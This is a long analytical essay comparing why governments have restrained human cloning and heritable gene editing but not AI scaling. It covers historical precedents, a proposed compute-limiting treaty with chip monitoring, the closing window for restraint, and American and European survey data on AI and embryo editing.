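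Human cloning had influential supporters, though Barnett may be right that no company pursued it as hard as companies now pursue AI. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that in 1997 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Nathan Myhrvold, wrote that "Fear of clones is just another form of racism." Such enthusiasm did not get far without a profitable product, which fits the incentive view, but the bans may also have come before anyone had found one.

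Money also can't explain why British clinics don't sell embryo scores when American companies do, since parents in both countries would pay for them. Weak incentives explain why a ban on heritable editing was easy to keep, but moral opposition is still needed to explain why anyone wanted one.

AI developers keep much of what they earn, they earn it quickly, and no close substitute exists. The view that money and rivalry decide therefore predicts that no major government will stop one of its own companies from training a larger model while investment stays near its present level. A single national law that stopped a company ready to go ahead would count heavily against the view. Disclosure laws and pauses that a company can end when it likes don't test the prediction.

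## The view that AI can be restrained as cloning and gene editing were

No national law has yet stopped a company from training a larger model, so people who think governments could pass one point to the history of other technologies. They argue that societies have decided against powerful technologies they could have developed. If so, scaling AI is also a choice, and governments could still decide against it.

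Max Tegmark argues in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) that people have stopped very profitable technologies before and can do it again. The interview took place a few days after his institute published its 2025 statement on superintelligence. He asks his interviewer to imagine how much money someone could make by cloning him a million times and improving the clones' DNA. But scientists and the public found the idea disgusting, he says, and it became "super stigmatized and eventually banned".

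The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, makes a more guarded version of the case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He lists the bioengineering of humans alongside nuclear technology and space weapons as things governments have limited, and adds that no army has raised cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although it is probably possible. But he points out that armies chose this for themselves, and admits that the record of preventing major powers from getting a technology they strongly want "isn't great". His plan therefore needs the United States and China each to decide, for its own reasons, against building superintelligence. A treaty would come afterwards, to assure each that the other was keeping its word.

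Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reach the same conclusion without mentioning cloning or gene editing. In the book's online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they note that the United States strictly regulates nuclear fuel, medicines, house-building and even nail care. They think much of this regulation does more harm than good, but they argue that if a society can slow technologies it would benefit from, it can surely slow one that would kill everybody. They would also like biochemists to do more experiments on making people healthier and smarter. If governments took their advice, AI development would stop and the biological routes to greater intelligence would speed up.

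### What happened to human cloning

To clone a person, a laboratory would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from that person's body cells and start a pregnancy with the result. Human cloning became realistic in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton quickly barred federal money for research on cloning people and asked a bioethics commission for advice. According to *A Rush to Caution*, the commission reported within 90 days and recommended keeping the funding ban. A commentator in MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly* said the moratorium "stops nothing", since nobody was known to be doing such research.

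Congress never turned the moratorium into a general ban. Most members opposed cloning to produce children, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes a bill that would have allowed the research with some restrictions and a 2009 bill that would have banned both kinds of cloning, but neither came to a vote. The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a person, although some states and many other countries have laws against it.

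The same disagreement prevented a treaty. Governments began discussing a convention at the United Nations in 2001, and Singapore's delegate said four years later that they still unanimously wanted to ban reproductive cloning. But some insisted on banning research cloning too. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, which it adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (United Nations press release, 2005). The declaration asks states to ban all human cloning insofar as it violates human dignity, and to ban genetic engineering that may do the same. Britain and China voted against it, although both opposed reproductive cloning.

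Tegmark's account is therefore too simple. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person in the nearly thirty years since Dolly, but national laws, professional disgust and poor technique all contributed to that. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and no reputable doctor could offer women those odds. The failed convention should also worry anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence. Governments agreed that human reproductive cloning should be banned, but they couldn't agree on how much related research to forbid. Dean Ball raises the same difficulty when he objects that any definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems.

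### Technologies that people left unbuilt

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, lists many other examples, many of them military. Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In an example from AI, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing.

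Maas argues that people underestimate how often governments give up technologies. People remember the dangerous weapons that governments built, while weapons that were proposed and dropped get little mention, if a public record exists at all. People also misread the cases they do know. When a government gives up a technology, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

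Maas is probably right about the direction of the error, but nobody knows how large it is. Some projects may be forgotten because few people wanted them. Many of his examples also have little to do with caution. Political infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons, and English inventors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. By Maas's account, only a few cases reflect treaties, public pressure or real concern about risk. Those few still support his argument, because they show that something other than technical failure can stop a project.

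AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI development, uses a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three candidates, and a colleague drew lessons from them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

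The largest case is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, though showing this would require research. For years the subject was almost taboo among climate scientists. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A norm that depends on a small community can evidently disappear when one respected member breaks it.

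The second case is nuclear power, where restraint has cost some countries tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths. Italy banned it outright, while American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The rules also stopped the industry from lowering its costs through experience. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would cut the cost almost in half, but a country that stops building plants gets none of the saving.

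In the third case, human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine quickly. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Ethics boards rarely allow them, and nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had won approval through ordinary trials. A drug company that ignored the boards would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps its business.

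All these sums describe what society gave up, which may be far more than any one company or government could have gained. Pfizer, for example, might have earned little extra by selling its vaccine two months earlier. AI Impacts calls this difference the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, and is unsure whether the actual incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The comparison with AI is also out of date. AI Impacts put annual AI funding at about $100 billion, far below the value at stake in geoengineering. The largest technology companies now plan to spend several times that $100 billion in 2026, much of it on AI.

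### Which conditions AI and biology meet

Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed a long development programme with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He says AI has these features only weakly or not at all. AI Impacts suggests that restraint is also easier when inspectors can recognise a facility while it is still under construction, as they can with a nuclear power station, and that a taboo works best on a field so young that few people have built careers in it.

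The table shows how well each of the four routes meets these conditions. The ratings are rough, especially those for public aversion, because survey results vary greatly with the question.

| Condition that favours restraint | AI scaling | Heritable genome editing | Embryo selection | Brain implants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profitable products along the way | No, each model earns revenue | Mostly, though the editing tools also serve somatic therapies | No, companies already sell scores | Partly, since medical implants come first |
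| One institution controls the work | No, though a few firms make nearly all the chips | No, though patent holders restrict the best tools | No | No |
| Public aversion | Partly, since many people who worry about AI also use it | Strong, especially against enhancement | Mixed | Partly, mainly against use in healthy people |
| Easily recognised facilities | Yes for large training runs | No, the work resembles ordinary IVF | No | Partly, since it needs brain surgery |
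| Young research community | No | Yes | Partly | No |

Heritable editing meets most of the conditions for restraint and AI meets very few, as supporters of the incentive view would expect. But AI clearly meets the condition about facilities, and heritable editing does not. A clinic could edit an embryo in a room that looks like any other fertility laboratory, and outsiders might learn of it only after a birth, as they did with He Jiankui's twins. Training a leading AI system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a great deal of electricity. Stigma did much to restrain gene editing, where inspection is hard, but restraint on AI would have to rely much more on inspection.

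Meeting the conditions isn't enough to produce restraint. The atomic bomb project met them in 1942, with no profitable intermediate products, a single owner in the US Army, and enormous, distinctive factories. The United States still built the bomb in about three years because it was at war and wanted it. Restraint can also succeed where the conditions are poor. British clinics obey a ban on selecting embryos by polygenic scores, which American companies sell freely. The conditions are therefore a much better guide to how easily a government could hold a technology back than to whether it will decide to.

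### Why the precedents may mislead

Maas and AI Impacts both looked for technologies that people held back, so their examples can't establish how often restraint works. Twenty sound examples would be an excellent record if there had only ever been 25 tempting and dangerous technologies, but a 4% success rate if there had been 500. We also can't tell which conditions caused the restraint without comparing these cases with technologies that met the same conditions and were developed anyway.

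A defender of the argument can reply that it is meant to refute the claim that nobody can ever stop a valuable technology, and that one sound example is enough to do so. But a forecaster needs to know how often restraint succeeds, and can't work that out from these collections of examples.

Another objection is that nobody was strongly tempted to clone people or edit embryos. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues for a ban on cloning, concedes that cloning to make children is on no respectable research agenda. Policymakers in dozens of countries rejected heritable editing around the turn of the century, according to National Geographic's *Should Gene Editing Be Performed on Human Embryos?*, but it was no closer to use than cloning was. Jamie Metzl, who served on the World Health Organization's expert committee on genome editing, says the tools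 were too imprecise, though some technical barriers are now beginning to fall. Aguirre's example of soldiers is even weaker, because nobody knows which genes would make a better soldier, and a cloned army would not grow up until after the general who ordered it had retired.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the temptation of AI depends on a mistake, since nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Aguirre similarly recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union made significant arms cuts after they realised that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker. It is reasonable to think that leaders would have little reason to race if they saw superintelligence this way, but few of them do. Soviet and American leaders had also seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities, while much of the evidence about superintelligence is still theoretical.

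The most serious difference between AI and the precedents is that one violator may be enough. Somebody who fears nuclear waste thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that stops most stations achieves most of its purpose. He Jiankui broke the norm against heritable editing, yet the norm survived and the harm was limited to a few children. If a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, a rule that nearly everybody obeys might still fail. Suppose 20 developers could each build such a system, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying a ban. The chance that all of them obey is

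$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

The ban would then probably fail even though each developer was very likely to comply. Governments can improve the odds by making each developer more likely to comply or by reducing the number of developers able to break the ban. Monitoring AI chips is mainly an attempt to reduce that number.

### A treaty based on chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that works this way. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, it might take a couple of years for somebody elsewhere to catch up. So they want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually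 includes nearly every country. It would sanction states that refuse to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

The treaty would prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ computing operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the level that triggers the EU's special duties and a hundredth of the level in New York's law. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on anything like the present scale.

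To enforce this, governments would trace the world's AI chips and move every large group of them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, and developers usually get about half of that in practice. A cluster of the largest permitted size would therefore reach the upper limit in

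$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times (5 \times 10^{14})} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about four years. It could pass the lower limit in two weeks, so small violations would be easy to hide but large ones would be painfully slow.

Aguirre would build some of the enforcement into the chips. A trusted station could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Chips could also stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed, or refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list. He thinks only a handful of companies would need to cooperate, because so few design and make the most advanced chips. He admits that people would object to the surveillance.

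These plans partly answer the objection about a single violator, because fewer people would be able to build a dangerous system in secret and other governments might have time to respond. The most powerful states would still have to agree, since nobody could impose the treaty on the United States or China. The Americans and Soviets set a precedent for intrusive inspection by letting each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties. But missiles earned no revenue, whereas Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, end America's technological lead and mean giving up useful AI systems.

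Proponents of this view say that the political will does not yet exist. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders hosted two Chinese experts in 2026 to discuss cooperation on AI safety, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat was letting any other country set the global standard. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne suggests starting with a smaller country. He wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then recruit other states. A British ban could give other countries a text to copy, but it would directly restrain few of the leading developers, because most are American or Chinese.

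### Why the option may expire

A government that decides against heritable editing in ten years' time will probably still be able to forbid it. AI may be different. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, published in August, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He works at MIRI and helped to draft its treaty. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who doubts that a long pause could last.)

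The main difficulty in restraining AI is that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Governments can watch a small number of huge data centres, but they would struggle to watch every room with half a dozen chips. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy survives. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Restraint is therefore much easier before anyone trains a dangerous model than afterwards.

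Chips are also spreading. Most of the world's AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres, but smugglers and lawful sellers are moving more chips elsewhere. Better methods of distributed training, in which separate clusters share one training run, would make these scattered chips more useful. One of the small clusters that the draft treaty permits would take four years to reach the treaty's upper limit, but a thousand of them working together perfectly could reach it in a day and a half. Slow connections between the clusters would waste much of that power, but researchers at leading companies keep publishing better methods.

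Meanwhile developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Estimates of this progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If the amount needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a system that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will fit under a limit of $10^{24}$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

That is about four years at the slowest estimated rate and just over one at the fastest. Governments would have to either keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers or restrict the research that causes the improvement. The draft treaty restricts the research, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The research restrictions would be the hardest part to enforce, because research leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre. If AI systems learn to do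 the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will achieve little.

Peter Barnett identifies 15 ways to lose the option of restraining AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The first five are all technical, such as more efficient training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Three of the four reversible ones are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection and their unwillingness to punish violators. So governments might well become willing to restrain AI only after the technology had made restraint impractical.

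The argument assumes that governments want to be highly certain. A government could slow its largest companies without tracing every chip, and would keep that ability for longer. The argument also comes from people who already favour a halt, though opponents of a halt could accept most of the reasoning about chips and copies.

Peter Barnett can't say when it will be too late to restrain AI, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He therefore recommends cheap precautions now, none of which would stop anyone from training a larger model. They include building location checks into new chips, encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying it, and making companies report what their systems can do.

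## Whether public opinion explains the difference

Even cheap precautions against advanced AI need politicians to vote for them, and politicians prefer to have public support. In the United States they seem to have it, since most Americans say that AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it. So if public opinion explains why AI has gone ahead and heritable editing has not, people must dislike the biological routes even more. They probably do dislike brain implants for healthy people and designing children for looks or talent more than AI, but this is much less clear for editing embryos to prevent disease.

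### A survey that covered both AI and enhancement

Pollsters usually ask about either AI or biology. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* covers both, using a survey of 10,260 American adults in the first week of November 2021. The pollsters randomly assigned each person to questions about either three uses of AI or three ways of enhancing people (Pew Research Center, 2022). Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so comparing their answers is fair.

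| Technology, if widely used | Good idea for society | Bad idea for society |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition by police | 46% | 27% |
| Algorithms that find false information on social media | 38% | 31% |
| Robotic exoskeletons for manual work | 33% | 24% |
| Driverless cars | 26% | 44% |
| Brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking | 13% | 56% |

Brain chips were by far the least popular. In the same survey, 78% said they would not want one, and 63% said the idea was meddling with nature.

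The sixth technology, editing embryos to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, divided people much more evenly. While 52% said it would cross a line we should not cross, 46% thought it no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves. For their own baby, 48% would want it and 49% would not, and 39% were unsure what it would do to society.

Americans therefore disliked one kind of biological enhancement more than three particular uses of AI. The survey can't show that they disliked it more than AI scaling, because it took place about a year before ChatGPT's release and did not ask whether companies should train larger models. People also wanted strict testing of both technologies, with 87% saying driverless cars should meet a higher standard than ordinary cars and 80% saying the editing of babies' genes should meet a higher standard than ordinary medical treatments.

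The answers also depended heavily on the purpose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement* reports that 77% favoured brain implants that help paralysed people move. 71% favoured gene editing to treat a disease someone already has, but 74% opposed gene editing to make a baby more attractive. These answers are consistent with how regulators treat implants.

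Support also depended on the method. When a question named no technique, 47% were at least somewhat excited about letting some people "far more quickly and accurately process information". When the same improvement required a chip in the brain, only 13% thought its widespread use would be a good idea. The two questions differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people object more to the surgery than to the extra intelligence. Just over half said an implant that didn't need surgery would be more acceptable.

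For fifty years scientists treated inheritance as the most important distinction in gene editing, but it is unclear whether the public agrees. Only 48% said that editing babies would be more acceptable if the changes did not pass to later generations, while 53% said the same about limiting editing to adults who could consent. Older polls are closer to the scientists' view. *What the man in the street thinks about human enhancement* (Cook, 2016) describes a review of 17 polls over thirty years, in which Americans supported gene therapy for seriously ill patients but opposed it in embryos, eggs and sperm. Cook adds that Pete Shanks, a consultant to the Center for Genetics and Society, drew a different conclusion from much the same information.

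### American views of AI in 2026

Three organisations surveyed Americans about AI in February and March 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 63% of 5,119 adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% said the government was not doing enough.

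The gap between that 74% and the 52% who said editing babies crosses a line is weak evidence that AI is the less popular of the two, because results differ even between surveys about AI. Annenberg let people answer that the government had done "about the right amount", and 26% did. Quinnipiac reports only whether people thought the government was doing enough, and 13% said it was. The two surveys differ even more on data centres. Within weeks of each other, Annenberg found that 49% opposed new ones in their area and Quinnipiac found that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 30% did. Quinnipiac also interviewed people by telephone, whereas Annenberg worked mostly online.

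If answers to similar questions about one technology can differ by 16 points, a gap of that size between questions about two technologies is weak evidence of a difference in public opinion. The questions also measure different things. A person can think editing embryos is wrong without wanting a law against it, or want AI regulated while using it every day.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, came closer to asking about AI scaling itself. It surveyed 2,000 adults, who first read a description of "superhuman AI" and of the arguments for and against it. Of these, 64% said companies should either never develop it or wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, including 30% who chose never. The institute campaigns for such limits, and the description mentioned "extreme risks", though it also mentioned "enormous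 benefits".

Support for particular rules looks less settled. The three most popular approaches in that survey included regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software, which is much looser. Some people must have supported both, probably because they want somebody to be in charge of AI but have not thought much about how.

### Attitudes to editing and selecting embryos

The best evidence on embryos comes from Meyer, Tan and colleagues' *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), which surveyed 6,823 Americans in January 2022 and randomly assigned each of them one of three services to consider: polygenic screening of embryos, gene editing of embryos, or a course for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Whichever service they considered, respondents were told that it was free and would raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. Those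 in the two embryo groups were also told to assume that the service was safe and that they were already having IVF.

| Service | No moral objection | Average stated chance of using it |
|---|---|---|
| SAT course | 76% | 69% |
| Polygenic screening | 58% | 43% |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% |

The benefit was the same in each case, so the differences must come from how people feel about the methods. Americans were clearly more comfortable with choosing an embryo than with altering one. This matches American law, under which companies may sell embryo scores but cannot apply for permission to edit embryos. Another part of the experiment suggests that acceptance could spread. The share of people willing to use polygenic screening was 5 percentage points higher among those told that nine in ten parents used it than among those told that one in ten did.

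These figures probably overstate how many people would use the services, because most parents would have to go through IVF first, and pay for it. They also differ sharply from earlier findings. *Public views on gene editing and its uses*, which surveyed about 1,000 people in each of ten European countries and the United States, found almost complete rejection of enhancement before birth. Meyer and colleagues contrast their 41% with a 2016 international survey in which only 18% agreed with gene editing for intelligence. But Meyer and colleagues' moral question was about "medical and nonmedical traits" together, so some of the 41% may have had disease in mind.

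*U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (Renner, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey of 2,517 American adults conducted in October 2025, found people more hesitant than hostile. Nearly half (47.7%) agreed at least somewhat that humanity should not have the power to make heritable (germline) edits. Almost 60% agreed that gene editing in general would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Yet 60.5% expected gene editing to be at least somewhat beneficial to society, and respondents split almost evenly over federal funding for research. On the moral statements about germline editing, the most common answer was "neither agree nor disagree".

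Europeans seem more favourable, at least when the purpose is medical. The Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 8,688 people in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. In all four countries, more people supported than opposed each of the three uses of embryo editing in the survey. Support was highest for editing an embryo that will start a pregnancy, to help eliminate a severe or life-threatening condition. This use is illegal in all four countries, but ESHRE's *European survey reveals broad support for fertility care* reports support for it ranging from 46% in Italy to 55% in the Netherlands.

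The trust is a charity that wants more choice for people with infertility or genetic conditions, and ESHRE's members treat such patients, so both have reason to welcome this result. A majority of 55% is also fairly small. Even so, it is hard to argue that these bans survive because most people demand them.

### Why IVF became popular and AI hasn't

People who expect opposition to genetic enhancement to fade often cite IVF. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans objected to it, and the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on research. The first IVF baby was born in July 1978, and a month later Harris found that over 60% of Americans supported IVF and would consider using it. In the 2022 experiment, 78% had no moral objection to IVF and only 6% called it wrong. A table of such polls in Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper on embryo selection also shows that in 2004 only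 28% of Americans approved of choosing embryos for traits such as strength or intelligence.

Americans have come to like AI less even as they have used it more, so familiarity does not always bring acceptance. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, show that the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of that rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Among adults under 30, who are among the most frequent users, concern continued to rise after 2023, from 42% to 55%.

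Quinnipiac University found the same pattern between April 2025 and March 2026. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

People who use AI are nevertheless less pessimistic about it than those who don't. In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already feel comfortable with it may use it more. Either way, something other than use has made national opinion more negative.

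Concern about jobs is the most likely reason. An IVF baby benefits its parents without harming the neighbours, whereas someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still expect AI to put people out of work. In McClain and Park's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

Heritable editing could follow either path. A healthy child who would otherwise have inherited a fatal disease might change opinion as quickly as the first IVF baby did. The birth of He Jiankui's twins brought condemnation, but he had broken the rules and the twins had no disease to cure. For editing to win acceptance as IVF did, the first births would probably have to be lawful and help parents the public sympathises with. Enhancement might then resemble AI more than IVF, because other parents would fear that their children were falling behind. In the 2021 survey,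 73% thought most parents would feel pressure to have their babies edited to protect against disease if the practice became widespread.

### The gap between opinion and law

| Practice | Opinion | Law in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Editing embryos against severe disease, four European countries | 46–55% in support (ESHRE) | Prohibited |
| Polygenic screening, United States | 58% have no moral objection (Meyer and colleagues) | On sale |
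| Brain chips for faster thinking, United States | 56% call them a bad idea (Pew Research Center) | No device approved for healthy people |
| AI, United States | 63% say it is advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center) | No limit on the size of models |

Public opinion and the law match in the two middle rows, though partly by coincidence, since the FDA would want evidence of benefit from a brain chip however popular it was. The law is stricter than the public appears to want in the first row and looser in the last. Opinion alone therefore can't explain why the law has restrained heritable editing so much more than AI.

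Public opinion might still explain the difference if laws take time to catch up with it. Much of Europe banned heritable editing in the 1990s, so the relevant opinion is what people thought then. American concern about AI jumped only in 2023, and three years is not long for Congress. This explanation is reasonable. If it is right and concern stays this high, binding limits on AI should follow within several years. But Congress wrote its rider on embryo editing within months of the first experiments on human embryos, so it can act quickly when no powerful interest objects.

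Laws may also shape opinion. Progress Educational Trust found that support for legal surrogacy averaged 68% in Britain and the Netherlands, which allow it, and 43% in Spain and Italy, which don't. Perhaps the first two countries allowed surrogacy because their citizens were already more relaxed about it. But people may also tend to accept whatever their own country permits, in which case some opposition to embryo editing results from the bans.

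### What turns an opinion into a law

Most people hold weak opinions on all these technologies, and weak opinions usually leave existing policy in place, whether that is a ban on heritable editing or no limit on training AI. A politician who wanted to change either policy would need supporters who cared a great deal about it.

Few people seem to feel strongly about AI in general. Quinnipiac University found that 80% of Americans were concerned about it, but only 38% were very concerned, and just 10% of workers were very concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Feelings are stronger when the effects are local. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. The share who thought government had regulated AI too little went from 65% to 68%, a change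 within the margin of error. Local moratoria on data centres are also the only outright bans that AI developers have met in the United States, as we would expect if the intensity of opinion matters more than the size of the majority.

Having a strong opinion on an issue is different from the issue's salience, meaning how much it affects people's votes. Somebody may feel strongly about AI and still choose a candidate based on taxes or immigration. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than President Trump, respondents answered "about the same" most often for AI regulation, at 24%. So in early 2026, many voters did not see AI as an issue that separated the parties. Embryo editing is probably even less salient, since no more than one in ten Americans had heard or read a lot about it in 2021.

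Resignation and distrust may also weaken the demand for AI laws. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI regardless of what they themselves wanted. Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and people who don't trust the regulator may not campaign to give it more power. That figure partly reflects who is in power, since Republicans were the more doubtful party in 2024 and Democrats were in 2026.

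Heritable editing has long had committed, organised opponents. Among highly religious Americans, 72% said that editing babies to prevent disease would cross a line, and 81% said the same of brain chips, compared with half of the least religious. Churches and anti-abortion groups had lobbied over embryos for decades before embryo editing became possible. Renner and colleagues found that only 29% of Republicans supported federal funding for gene-editing research, compared with 54% of Democrats, so a Republican politician who tried to drop the rider would probably lose more support than he gained.

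Religion can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and the Netherlands are much less religious than the United States but also ban heritable editing. The groups that oppose restrictions matter too, and fertility doctors are a much weaker lobby than the AI industry. Organised opposition to AI is newer than opposition to heritable editing. It has to unite people who fear for their jobs, their electricity bills or the survival of humanity, and they don't all want the same law.

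### A survey that would settle the comparison

No survey has asked people about all four routes to greater intelligence on equal terms. The 2022 experiment shows how to do it. Researchers would randomly assign each person one route to consider (embryo editing, embryo selection, a brain implant or a more capable AI system) and describe the same benefit, risk and price for each. Within each group, they would vary who gains and whether the change can be reversed. They would then ask everyone whether the law should impose no rule, require a licence or ban the route.

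To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two groups, when a share $p$ of people favours a ban, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people. If about half of people favour a ban and the researchers want to detect a gap of 5 percentage points, that comes to 1,600 people per route, or 6,400 in all. This is slightly fewer than Meyer and colleagues recruited, though weighting the sample to match the population would push the number up.

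Such a survey would show whether people object to biological enhancement as such, but not whether they care enough to affect the law. To find that out, researchers could ask the same people to choose between imaginary election candidates who differ on AI and embryo editing as well as on taxes and health care. The votes a candidate lost by taking an unpopular position on each technology would measure how much that issue matters to voters. Researchers would also need to repeat the survey every year or two in several countries to see whether opinion changes before a law does or only afterwards.

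## Whether biology would be ahead without the bans

Biological enhancement would almost certainly still be far behind AI today even if every country had left embryo editing, embryo selection and brain implants entirely to scientists and their customers. The main reasons are that the key discoveries came late and children take a long time to grow up. Law and public opinion therefore probably didn't decide which route is ahead.

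CRISPR gene editing became available in 2012. If a clinic had used it successfully on an embryo within a year or so, the first edited child would now be about twelve. For edited adults to be working in laboratories in 2026, parents would have needed the technique before 2005, when nobody had a practical way to edit an embryo and geneticists knew almost nothing about which variants affect intelligence. Embryo selection is no further along, since the first baby whose parents used a polygenic score was born in mid-2020, according to Gwern's cost-benefit analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and will turn twenty in 2040.

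That answers the question for today. It is harder to say how much biology could deliver eventually, and whether the bans have delayed it.

### What choosing an embryo can add

The average gain from picking the highest-scoring embryo depends on how many embryos there are, how much they differ genetically, and how well the score detects the difference:

$$G = i_n \, \sigma \, r$$

Here $i_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The term $\sigma$ is the spread of the trait's genetic component among sibling embryos, and $r$ is the correlation between the score and that component. A perfect score has an $r$ of 1.

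Shulman and Bostrom assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points. With perfect prediction, the best of ten embryos beats a random one by

$$1.54 \times 7.5 \times 1 \approx 11.5 \text{ points},$$

which is the figure that *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, reproduces. The post expected scientists to identify the relevant genes within five to ten years. Ten years later, prediction is still far from perfect.

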